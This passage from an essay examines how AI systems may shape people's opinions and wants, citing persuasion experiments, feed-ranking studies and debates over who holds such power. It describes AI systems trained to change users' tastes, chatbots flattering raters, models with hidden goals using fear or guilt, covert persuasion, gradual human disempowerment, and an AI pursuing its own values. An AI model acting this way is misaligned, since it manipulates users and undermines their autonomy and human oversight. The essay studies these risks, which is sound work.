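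The tests also help explain why people disagree about nudges, which steer choices by changing how options appear without removing any. In his 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes describes the dispute between those who think nudges help people avoid mistakes and those who see them as covert control through people's biases. He also mentions research in which teaching people simple skills, such as understanding risks, worked better than nudging them. Such teaching is open and leaves people better able to resist later attempts to influence them.

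### Why a system may change tastes without instructions to do so

Engineers usually train an AI system to get a high score on a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing the system does. When the rule is meant to represent what a person wants, it normally treats those wants as fixed. Carroll and colleagues studied what happens when they are not. In their model, a person's tastes at time *t*, written *θ*<sub>t</sub>, determine how the person rates the system's action *a*<sub>t</sub>, and the system's actions can change the tastes that come next. A system that tries to please people at every moment then maximizes

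Σ<sub>t</sub> *R*(*a*<sub>t</sub>, *θ*<sub>t</sub>)

where *R* is the rating that someone with those tastes gives to that action.

This sum has no term for changing anyone's tastes. But later tastes depend partly on earlier actions, so training that searches for higher totals will tend to favour actions that make people easier to please, if such actions exist and the search finds them. Carroll and colleagues argue that feed-ranking programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to earn reward, have roughly this objective. Their reward is usually a click or another sign of engagement, which depends on the user's tastes at the time.

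A hypothetical program picks what a man watches on television for ten weeks. He likes documentaries and would rate each week of them 6. If the program showed him reality shows instead, he would rate each of the first two weeks 2. By then he would have acquired a taste for them, and he would rate each of the remaining eight weeks 9. With his original tastes, he would have rated each of those eight weeks only 3.

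| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 6 a week | 6 a week | 60 |
| Reality shows, by his tastes at the time | 2 a week | 9 a week | 76 |
| Reality shows, by his original tastes | 2 a week | 3 a week | 28 |

A program that chooses the shows with the highest sum of his weekly ratings will show him reality shows, which total 76 against 60 for documentaries. If his original tastes count throughout, documentaries win by 60 to 28, so which policy is better depends on which tastes count. The difference between 76 and 60 also does not mean that he has gained 16 units of anything, because he gave the ratings behind the 60 as a lover of documentaries and most of those behind the 76 after converting to reality shows.

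His original tastes should not always decide. If the numbers stayed the same but piano lessons replaced the reality shows, he would find the first two weeks a chore and then love playing, although his former self would still have preferred documentaries. Most people would now favour the change. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, in which a different story attached to the same mathematics can make an influence look desirable or sinister.

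Judging an AI system by how well it serves people's original preferences has other drawbacks. If a man starts therapy with unhealthy habits of thought that he approves of, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one even though he is unhappy.

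They compare eight such rules, and each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every version of the person, including versions the system would create, rates the result at least as highly as having no system at all. If the television viewer could find programmes he rates above 2.8 a week by himself, this rule forbids the reality shows and, with the same numbers, the piano lessons. In many cases it allows the system only to do nothing.

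Designers can change a system's incentives by changing how far ahead it plans. After four weeks, the reality shows have earned 22 points and documentaries would have earned 24. After five weeks, the reality shows lead 31 to 30. A program that plans only four weeks ahead therefore has no incentive to change this man's tastes. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible sets of tastes and an irreversible change. If the long-run average rating is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

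A short planning horizon is also risky. Clickbait gets an immediate click but damages the user's trust later, so a program that ignores later effects will recommend it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

Chatbots may acquire similar habits in another way. Companies commonly train them on people's comparisons of finished answers. Someone who has just read an answer may rate it highly because it was flattering, sounded authoritative or hid its weaknesses, and training then reinforces the qualities that earned the high rating. Carroll and colleagues think this could explain why chatbots flatter their users.

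Their small, invented examples prove that the incentive can exist, but they do not show how often a real system finds such a strategy or how far real people's tastes would move. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's tastes would have developed if the system had done nothing. This resembles the comparison Lukes needs, and it can be just as hard to make. A video feed has to show something, so it is unclear what doing nothing would mean.

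### An elite that prepares its future majorities

Governments and parties can also gain by changing opinions before they need to. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models an elite that needs majority support for whatever it does. In each period there are two possible policies. The elite's preference between them depends on events it cannot predict with certainty, and it gets a fixed benefit if its preferred policy goes through. It can change the share of the public that supports each policy, but the cost rises faster than the size of the change, so moving opinion by 20 points costs more than twice as much as moving it by 10. Opinion then stays there until somebody moves it again.

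Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to the elite and that changing the views of a share *x* of the public costs 10*x*². The policy the elite wants now has 80 per cent support, but in the next and final period the elite is equally likely to want that policy or the alternative. If it leaves opinion alone now and later wants the alternative, it will have to lower support from 80 to 50 per cent, at a cost of 0.9. The expected cost is therefore 0.45. If it lowers support to 70 per cent now, at a cost of 0.1, lowering it to 50 per cent later would cost 0.4, which is an expected cost of 0.2. The expected total is then 0.3. The elite therefore does better by weakening support for a policy it currently wants.

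Kunievsky proves that a single elite always either moves public opinion towards an even split or leaves it alone, because an evenly divided public is the easiest to swing in either direction. Kunievsky calls this polarization, meaning that the public is far from agreement, not that people hate each other.

The model treats AI mainly as a fall in the cost of persuasion. When persuasion costs less, the elite intervenes in more cases and moves opinion faster. If support in the example starts at 90 per cent, preparing for a change of policy costs too much to be worthwhile, so the elite does nothing. If the cost of persuasion falls by half, the elite brings support down to about 77 per cent.

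The result can change when two elites with opposite aims take turns in power. An even split is risky because the rival can shift opinion just as cheaply. The elite in power may therefore build a majority so large that the rival will not pay to overturn it. With a cost of 10*x*² and one turn left, the rival would move opinion by up to about 32 points, so a majority of about 82 per cent is safe. At half the cost, a safe majority is about 95 per cent. If the cost falls below 4*x*², no majority is safe. In Kunievsky's computer solutions for long contests, large majorities can similarly last when persuasion is expensive, but when it is cheap, neither side can protect one and opinion drifts towards an even split.

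These results depend on the strong assumptions that the public never notices what the elite is doing and that persuasion always works if the elite spends enough on it. The model also assumes that the elite cares only about the policy, whereas real politicians also want to win the next election and would hesitate to make their own programme less popular. It does not distinguish between informing people, rewarding them for their support and changing their values through schooling, so much of what it treats as moving opinion would not count as the third dimension of power. The elite may even be benevolent, slowly persuading the public of something true. The model does show that an elite can have a reason to shape opinion on a question long before it wants anything from the answer, when there is no conflict for an observer to see.

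## How far AI has been shown to change opinions and wants

Kunievsky's hypothetical elite can move public opinion as far as it is willing to pay for, but real persuaders may not be able to. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI systems can change people's opinions. In most of these experiments, people rate how much they agree with a statement, talk to a chatbot about it and then rate it again. A comparison group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated. Researchers measure the persuasive effect as the difference between the two groups' ratings afterwards.

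### Open persuasion

In text conversations, AI systems now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and several groups of people argue for ten British policy proposals. Each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

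All 56 human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the proposals, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The table shows how many points each group moved people, compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and how much further the AI moved them.

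| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a human.

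The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. The number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information.

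Facts also matter more than trying to sound persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that an AI model told to supply relevant facts and counterarguments, without trying to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, which was not detectably worse than a model told to persuade. A model that had to persuade without evidence did much worse. Halving the length of the conversation made no detectable difference, so the number of claims may matter less for conspiracy theories than for policy.

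An earlier experiment by researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had similar results. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, more than 42,000 people in Britain talked with 19 models about several hundred political issues. Their views moved by about 10 points on average, and conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single written messages. Larger models were more persuasive, but extra training for persuasion and instructions to include a lot of information had larger effects. Tailoring arguments to the person added little.

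Chatbots make less accurate claims the harder they try to persuade people, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* summarizes the finding. A company that trains a model only to change minds may therefore make it less truthful without intending to.

AI can persuade people of false claims about as well as true ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and participants trusted AI more after a model argued for the theory than after one argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the theory.

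During election campaigns, the effects have varied by country. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 US election. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. About one in ten people in those two countries changed their stated voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. One possible reason is that American voters already knew more about the two famous candidates, but the experiments did not test this.

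AI can also persuade people to give money, at least in small amounts. In the final experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence.

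Most of the effect on opinions fades. In other experiments, about half of the chatbots' effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to Vanguard. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, and 2,782 people re-rated the policy proposals. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. It is unusual for a single conversation to have a measurable effect after that long, but an actor who needed lasting support would have to keep repeating the argument.

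### Hidden persuasion

People may resist an argument if they know someone is trying to change their minds, so an assistant that hides its purpose might seem more dangerous. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 participants. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

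Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as far. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

Unlike most persuasion experiments, the study by Velez and colleagues let people use the chatbot for their own purposes. Its results are strong evidence against the idea that an assistant can change its users' views unnoticed through occasional remarks. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument.

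An average shift of 1 point could arise in different ways, though. The chatbot might move only the one user in twenty who mentions the policy, but by 20 points each, or everyone might mention it and move by 1 point. A company could gain a great deal in the first case by making the subject come up more often, but would gain little in the second because everyone already mentions it.

The gap between covert and open influence might also narrow with time. If the 21-point effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, only about 3 points would remain months later. Meanwhile, an assistant that people kept using could continue to influence them covertly. Eight weeks is too short to show whether the small shifts from covert influence would add up.

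The chatbot also had a hard task, since it argued against opinions people already held. It might do better on questions they had never considered. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, few people would have had a firm favourite among thousands of titles, and the chatbot kept about half its effect when told to conceal its aim. However, everyone in that experiment had come to choose a book, so the chatbot did not have to wait for the subject to arise.

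A trial by Google DeepMind also found that an AI model with a hidden goal could influence people who were already discussing the subject. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes how 10,101 people in Britain, India and the United States either read information cards or talked with Gemini 3 Pro about policy, money or health. Some versions of the model had instructions to manipulate people, while others had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone. The versions instructed not to deceive still changed some people's beliefs. They used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in 8.8 per cent of their replies, compared with 30.3 per cent for the versions instructed to manipulate. How often a model tried to manipulate people did not reliably predict how well it succeeded.

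Hiding who wrote an argument seems to matter less than getting people to consider it. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments and moved nearly 10 points towards them. Whether a label attributed the argument to an AI system or a human expert made no meaningful difference, although more than 90 per cent of those who saw a label believed it. But such labels only identify the writer, and don't warn readers that the writer may be trying to mislead them or that there is another side.

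### Getting people to listen

Someone who wants to persuade openly has to get people's attention first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate persuasion into two steps, in which people must receive a message before they can accept it. Laboratory experiments pay people to take part, which ensures that they receive the message.

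Political campaigns have to get voters to talk to an AI system themselves. During the 2026 US midterm campaign, a Democratic consulting firm told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million text messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations between voters and AI systems. That is about 1.2 conversations per hundred texts. If each conversation moved one person by 10 points and no one received more than one text, the average shift among all recipients would be just over a tenth of a point.

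An open attempt to persuade can also put people off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that people in Britain and the United States found political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it aimed to persuade them. In Britain they were also less willing to take part. A hidden persuader avoids this reaction, but the eight-week experiment suggests it may get few chances to persuade.

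AI may still make persuasion cheaper. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving would help a campaign with a limited budget, but it is much smaller than the low cost of generating text might suggest.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence outside experiments of the large effects found in them. The US midterms fit this view but are a weak test of it. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that campaigns, mostly Republican, spent more than $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and that the Democrats won heavily, as many polls had predicted. The advertisements could have helped the Republicans without preventing their defeat.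 They were also fixed messages, often with scenes too absurd to believe, so their effect is little guide to how persuasive a chatbot could be in conversation.

### Influence through writing and summaries

A writing assistant can influence its users' opinions without raising the subject itself. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and both their writing and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards that side.

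Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two similar experiments with 2,582 people, described in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. Participants' views again moved towards the assistant's position. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not protect them. These results qualify those of Velez and colleagues by showing that people can be influenced without noticing while they are actively thinking about an issue. But the surveys came soon after the writing, so the shifts may have been short-lived.

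AI systems also change how people's opinions look to others. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the original meaning. The researchers then used a set of classifiers to score each text from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour).

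The models tended to push posts in particular directions, such as towards gun control and feminism and against atheism. They did this even among posts that stayed on the same side of the issue, so a user might accept the new version without noticing that it was more or less emphatic than the old one. Models from different companies had largely similar biases. A model's bias tended to match the opinion it gave when the researchers asked for one, but the link was only moderate and had exceptions. For instance, the models spoke favourably of atheism but made posts about it less favourable.

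Those are measured changes in text. To estimate what they might do to opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mathematical model in which people partly keep their original views and partly adopt those they see around them. In simplified form, a person's next opinion is

*λx*<sub>0</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*y*

where *x*<sub>0</sub> is the person's original opinion, *y* is the average opinion in other people's posts after AI has rewritten them, and *λ* is the person's stubbornness, between 0 and 1.

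Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.4 and AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. The posts then average 0.44. If *λ*, which measures how stubborn people are, is 0.1, their average opinion rises to 0.436 after one round. Their next posts start from that higher level, and AI raises them again. The average opinion eventually settles at about 0.59, so an initial change of 0.04 in the posts leads to a change of 0.19 in opinion. If *λ* is 0.3, it settles at about 0.48.

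In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the long-run shift in opinion was up to 8.9 times as large as the direct effect of the rewriting. The simulations did not measure whether real users changed their minds. The model assumes that people keep moving towards what they read, and the size of the result depends heavily on how readily they do so. The eight-week experiment gives some reason to expect less movement, although it tested a chatbot's arguments rather than posts that seemed to come from friends.

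Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature on X (formerly Twitter) that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. They gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, and the instructions X had published for the feature. Another AI model classified the resulting 1,170 claims. Of Grok's claims about pro-choice posts, 35 per cent supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. Most of its claims about pro-life posts supported the post, and 4 per cent opposed it.

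The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. Most of the imbalance came from a guideline that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives. Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. The guideline did not mention abortion, so X may not have intended this result. But the test shows that a platform can tilt a large number of explanations by changing one sentence. Nobody measured how much those explanations change readers' views.

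### Changing the order of a feed

Large experiments during the 2020 US election found that changing what people saw on social media had little effect on their political attitudes. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some users saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by the platform's algorithm. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw noticeably different material, but their political knowledge and polarization did not change significantly. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut how much material Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

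Later experiments on X have found effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to identify posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or democratic norms. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, they moved these posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Participants who saw less hostility felt about 2 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder.

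*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier and colleagues, helps explain why the 2020 studies might have missed an effect. In 2023 they assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one took more conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who switched the other way did not shift in the opposite direction. The ranking algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off.

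If a program changes whom people choose to follow, turning it off will not undo its influence. The 2020 experiments mostly involved people who had already used ranked feeds for years, so they measured the effect of stopping ranking, which may differ greatly from the effect ranking had already had on those people. The results from X also come from one platform at one time, and neither kind of political effect found there shows that X's owner intended it.

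### From opinions to lasting wants

Most of these experiments measured agreement with a policy or belief in a claim. Both can change while a person's wants stay the same. For example, a resident of the factory town might start to support the clean-air ordinance after learning that filters are cheaper than she thought. Many of the measured shifts may be of this kind, since much of AI's persuasive effect seems to come from the facts it presents. A 100-point agreement scale cannot distinguish these shifts from changes in what people value.

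Opinions are also an unreliable guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both and found sizable effects on political behaviour. Drawing on that research, Hackenburg and colleagues note that effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour. Filling a conversation with information works well for changing opinions but is less effective at getting people to take political action.

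AI advice may even change behaviour without changing beliefs much. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and let some of them discuss inflation and their finances with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economics and their uncertainty about inflation largely unchanged. An assistant could therefore have considerable control over what people do by telling them how to act on the beliefs and goals they already have.

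The donation experiment comes closer to testing for a lasting want. If the AI had made people more generous towards Save the Children, they should have given more when they had another chance. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and could detect no remaining effect of the single conversation that had changed their first donation. Repeated conversations might create a habit of giving, but the experiment did not include any.

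Few of these studies lasted long enough to observe the slow changes that Elster and Lukes describe. The longest exposure to a persuasive chatbot was eight weeks, and the longest follow-up was ten months after a single conversation. A person might take years to stop wanting something that an assistant never mentions. To test this, researchers would have to follow people who use different assistants and record which complaints they stop making and how they answer policy questions.

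Rival AI systems could weaken one another's influence, but this too is largely untested. In most experiments, each person heard from one AI system and no one argued against it. Costello and colleagues did find that a later correction could reverse the effect of a model that had argued for a conspiracy theory. But people who used only one assistant would not get such corrections automatically, and they might not get them from a second assistant if it had the same bias. Many of the models that rewrote social media posts did share a bias.

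Assistants might also pull different users in different directions. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) describes an audit in which 167 people in five American states asked ChatGPT the same political questions through their own accounts. When ChatGPT could use its memory of them, its answers leaned slightly towards their own party, although the result was not statistically clear. Over years, such a lean might make people surer of what they already think. It would give the company control over an election only if the company wanted that effect and could direct it.

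## Whether an AI system can hold this kind of power

If an AI system changes what people choose or want, somebody may be exercising power over them, but it is not obvious who. In his 2025 preface in Circus Bazaar, Lukes attributes social power only to human agents, acting alone or in groups, and not "to machines or algorithms". His reason is that people who call someone powerful usually mean to hold that person accountable and assume that the power serves its holder's interests, and neither idea applies easily to a program.

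Accountability is only one reason to care about power. *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes 2012) borrows a list of reasons from the philosopher Peter Morriss: people want to know who can affect them, whom to praise or blame, and how free a society leaves its citizens. A borrower whose loan depends on a program needs to know what the program responds to, even if blaming the program would be absurd.

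### Models as cultural technologies

Lukes draws on *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025). They compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price condenses what people know about costs and wants into one number, and a buyer can act on it without knowing how the product was made. A language model similarly condenses a vast body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

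On this account, agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Farrell and colleagues argued in March 2025 that large models were fundamentally different from agents and that making them bigger would not change this, although they saw no reason in principle why a future artificial system could not be an agent. The Knight First Amendment Institute's follow-up essay, *AI as Social Technology*, keeps this view and calls it a "category error" to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

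AI systems in use by late 2026 already do much of what Farrell and colleagues attribute only to agents. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To repair a program, such a system reads the code, guesses at the cause of a fault, tests the guess and tries another if the test fails. In doing so, it acts on something outside itself and revises a hypothesis in light of evidence. AI has also solved major mathematical problems, which is hard to describe as summarizing what people had already written. The comparison with a library fits a language model on its own better than a system that gives the model tools, a memory and a way to check its work.

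New goals are a harder case. These systems constantly set themselves intermediate goals, but a person usually supplies the task, so Farrell and colleagues still have a point about self-motivation. But a soldier at a checkpoint has power over the people who want to pass, even though someone else decided to put a checkpoint there.

A social technology can also be an agent. Bureaucracies are on the list of social technologies, and Lukes counts institutions among the agents that can hold power. A tax office, for example, sorts people into crude categories and also decides whom to audit.

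Lukes adds that AI models lack independent judgment, by which he means the ability to stand back and tell what is moral from what is merely customary. If he is right, it makes little sense to blame a model. But a model may still affect people a great deal, and Lukes himself thinks the powerful need not intend or even notice the effects of their power.

### The company's power or the system's

Lazar argues that the power belongs to whoever effectively controls the system. If a program only applies rules that somebody wrote in advance, it is a tool, and the people who put it in place hold the power. The e-book experiment fits this description because the instruction to push sponsored books came from the people running the shop. Grok's explanations of posts on X fit it too, since they followed the platform's guidelines.

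By Lukes's standard, a company can also have power over results it never chose, if it could have discovered and corrected them. When an update reverses which row of products a shopping model favors, the model's maker may therefore have power over sellers, but not control, because it did not want the model to favor any particular row.

Lazar also thinks that an AI system can itself hold power. His rough test is that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under some other agent's effective control. The test does not require A to be conscious or a moral agent. He considers chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users.

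A company that can rewrite a chatbot's instructions, retrain it or switch it off has a good deal of control over it, but the company can only correct what it notices. A popular chatbot holds far more conversations than anyone could read, and training may have given it leanings that nobody has measured. Effective control is therefore a matter of degree, and a company and its system may both have power over the same user, as a manager and a clerk may both have power over the same applicant. A system would most clearly have power of its own if it kept bringing about a result after the company had tried to prevent that result.

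### Drift that nobody intends

It is also possible that nobody holds the power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any person or AI system trying to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that these institutions currently serve people's wants fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people to work, pay taxes and pass on ideas, so they cannot neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

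Suppose the factory town gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on residents' wages. If smoke drives a quarter of the residents away, the town loses about 20 per cent of its revenue, so even a council that doesn't care about their health has a reason to reduce the smoke. Then suppose the factory replaces most of its workers with machines, and taxes on wages bring in only 10 per cent of revenue. If a quarter of the residents left, the town would lose 2.5 per cent. The residents would still have their votes, but the council would have much less financial reason to keep them from leaving.

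National economies depend on people in a similar way. Wages have made up around 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI systems did most of the work, most people would earn less, and businesses would have less reason to make what those people want. Governments funded by oil revenue already find it easier to ignore their citizens. Income from AI could have the same effect on other governments, and automated police and armies would not refuse orders the way human ones sometimes do.

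Culture matters most for the third dimension of power. In the past, beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems come to write, recommend and even read much of what circulates, an idea could keep spreading even if it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to favour ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on.

People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A firm that has a person check every decision may lose business to one that does not, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies in one area can also cause problems in another. If a government taxes AI profits to give everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. All of this could happen even if every AI system involved did what its owner asked.

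*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents rather than one. But Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on incentives and historical parallels, and do not measure how far the process has gone. Their argument also requires AI to replace people in almost every role instead of making them more productive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption needs a defence, since people who lose their wages also stop buying what AI companies sell. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that an economy could come to run mostly for the benefit of AI operations, but this is the most speculative part of their argument.

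Even if nobody intends the overall result, people intend many of the steps. A company that lobbies against regulation does so deliberately, to protect its profits. Hayward and Lukes disagree about whether to speak of power when nobody intends the overall result. Their example is American cities where poor and black residents cannot get decent housing. Some of this is due to landlords who discriminate and officials who do nothing, and both writers call that power. The rest comes from the uncoordinated choices of many buyers, renters and lenders. Lukes would not call this part power unless identifiable people, separately or together, could have made a difference. Hayward would include it if the constraints on people are serious, unequal and possible to remedy, because otherwise students of power would neglect some of the worst limits on freedom.

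### Power and luck

Somebody usually benefits from drift, but that does not show that they caused it. The political scientist Keith Dowding has long warned against this inference. In an interview with Zan Boag in the magazine New Philosopher, he gives the example of British farmers after the Second World War. They were about 2 per cent of voters and not concentrated in marginal constituencies, but both Conservative and Labour governments often did what they wanted. One explanation is that food production was strategically important, so the government wanted much the same things as the farmers. Dowding calls the farmers "systematically lucky", meaning that the way society was arranged gave them what they wanted without effort. In *Rational Choice and Political Power* (2019), he argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky in this way.

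Dowding built on definitions by the philosopher Brian Barry, which Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, quote and criticize. Barry calls the chance of getting what you want without trying your luck, and the amount that trying adds to that chance your decisiveness. So

chance of success if you try = luck + decisiveness

Suppose lobbying raises farmers' chance of getting a subsidy from 90 to 95 per cent, and raises a charity's chance of getting money for shelters from 10 to 50 per cent. If both lobby, the farmers succeed almost twice as often, but the charity's lobbying makes eight times as much difference to its chances. One case doesn't show who is more powerful, because Barry measures power by how much opposition an actor could overcome, and the farmers have not met any.

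Lukes and Haglund object that luck explains nothing. Winning a lottery may be luck, but if the same group benefits year after year, there must be a reason. They add that Scandinavian countries distribute income very differently from other capitalist countries, so how much capitalists get depends on political choices. Calling capitalists lucky hides those choices. Dowding replies that by luck he does not mean pure chance, and he agrees that privilege reproduces itself. He wants to know whether people are acting to preserve it or whether it persists without their help, because each calls for a different response.

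Dowding's distinction between luck and power is sound, though "luck" is probably a poor word for an advantage that lasts for decades. He tests for power by asking whether a group could fight back if someone challenged its interests. The test for control helps here too. If British farmers had wanted to grow less food after the war, a government short of food would presumably have refused. If U.S. Steel had wanted clean air in Gary, the city's politicians would probably have been glad to act. Both got their way with little visible effort, but only the steel company's wishes seem to have decided the outcome.

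### When a model's tastes spread

In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile, defensive personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out Sydney-like behaviour even in models from other companies. There is no sign that anybody planned this. AI companies now usually adjust their products to prevent it, and the pattern seems to have had no means to resist, so by Dowding's test Sydney was lucky rather than powerful.

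A model's tendencies could spread in the same way through the drafts that people copy. Suppose 1,000 councils use the same model to draft street plans, and it tends to suggest roundabouts. Of these councils, 700 build them, but only 400 would have if the model had tended to suggest traffic lights. New models are trained on the published plans, and roundabouts come to seem the normal choice. The manufacturer of roundabout signs gets 300 extra orders, but this is luck, because the manufacturer did nothing to cause the model's tendency and could not have changed it.

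The model differs from the manufacturer because the streets did change with its tastes. Whether it controlled them depends on whether it was aiming to get more roundabouts built or merely had a habit of suggesting them. One way to tell is to see what it does when councils start to refuse. If it has only a habit, it will keep suggesting roundabouts at the same rate, or draft traffic lights when asked. If it has an aim, it may argue harder, leave out the costs or propose roundabouts under another name.

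Katja Grace's essay *Partial value takeover without world takeover* is about a system that has an aim. Grace thinks that most AI systems with unusual values would do better to promote them openly, as people do, than to hide them until they are strong enough to seize control of the world, as discussions of AI risk often imagine. In her example, an AI system likes red vertical stripes near the letter X. It could design a flag with them, invent an emoji or start a slang word, and if it talks to billions of people a day, some of this might catch on.

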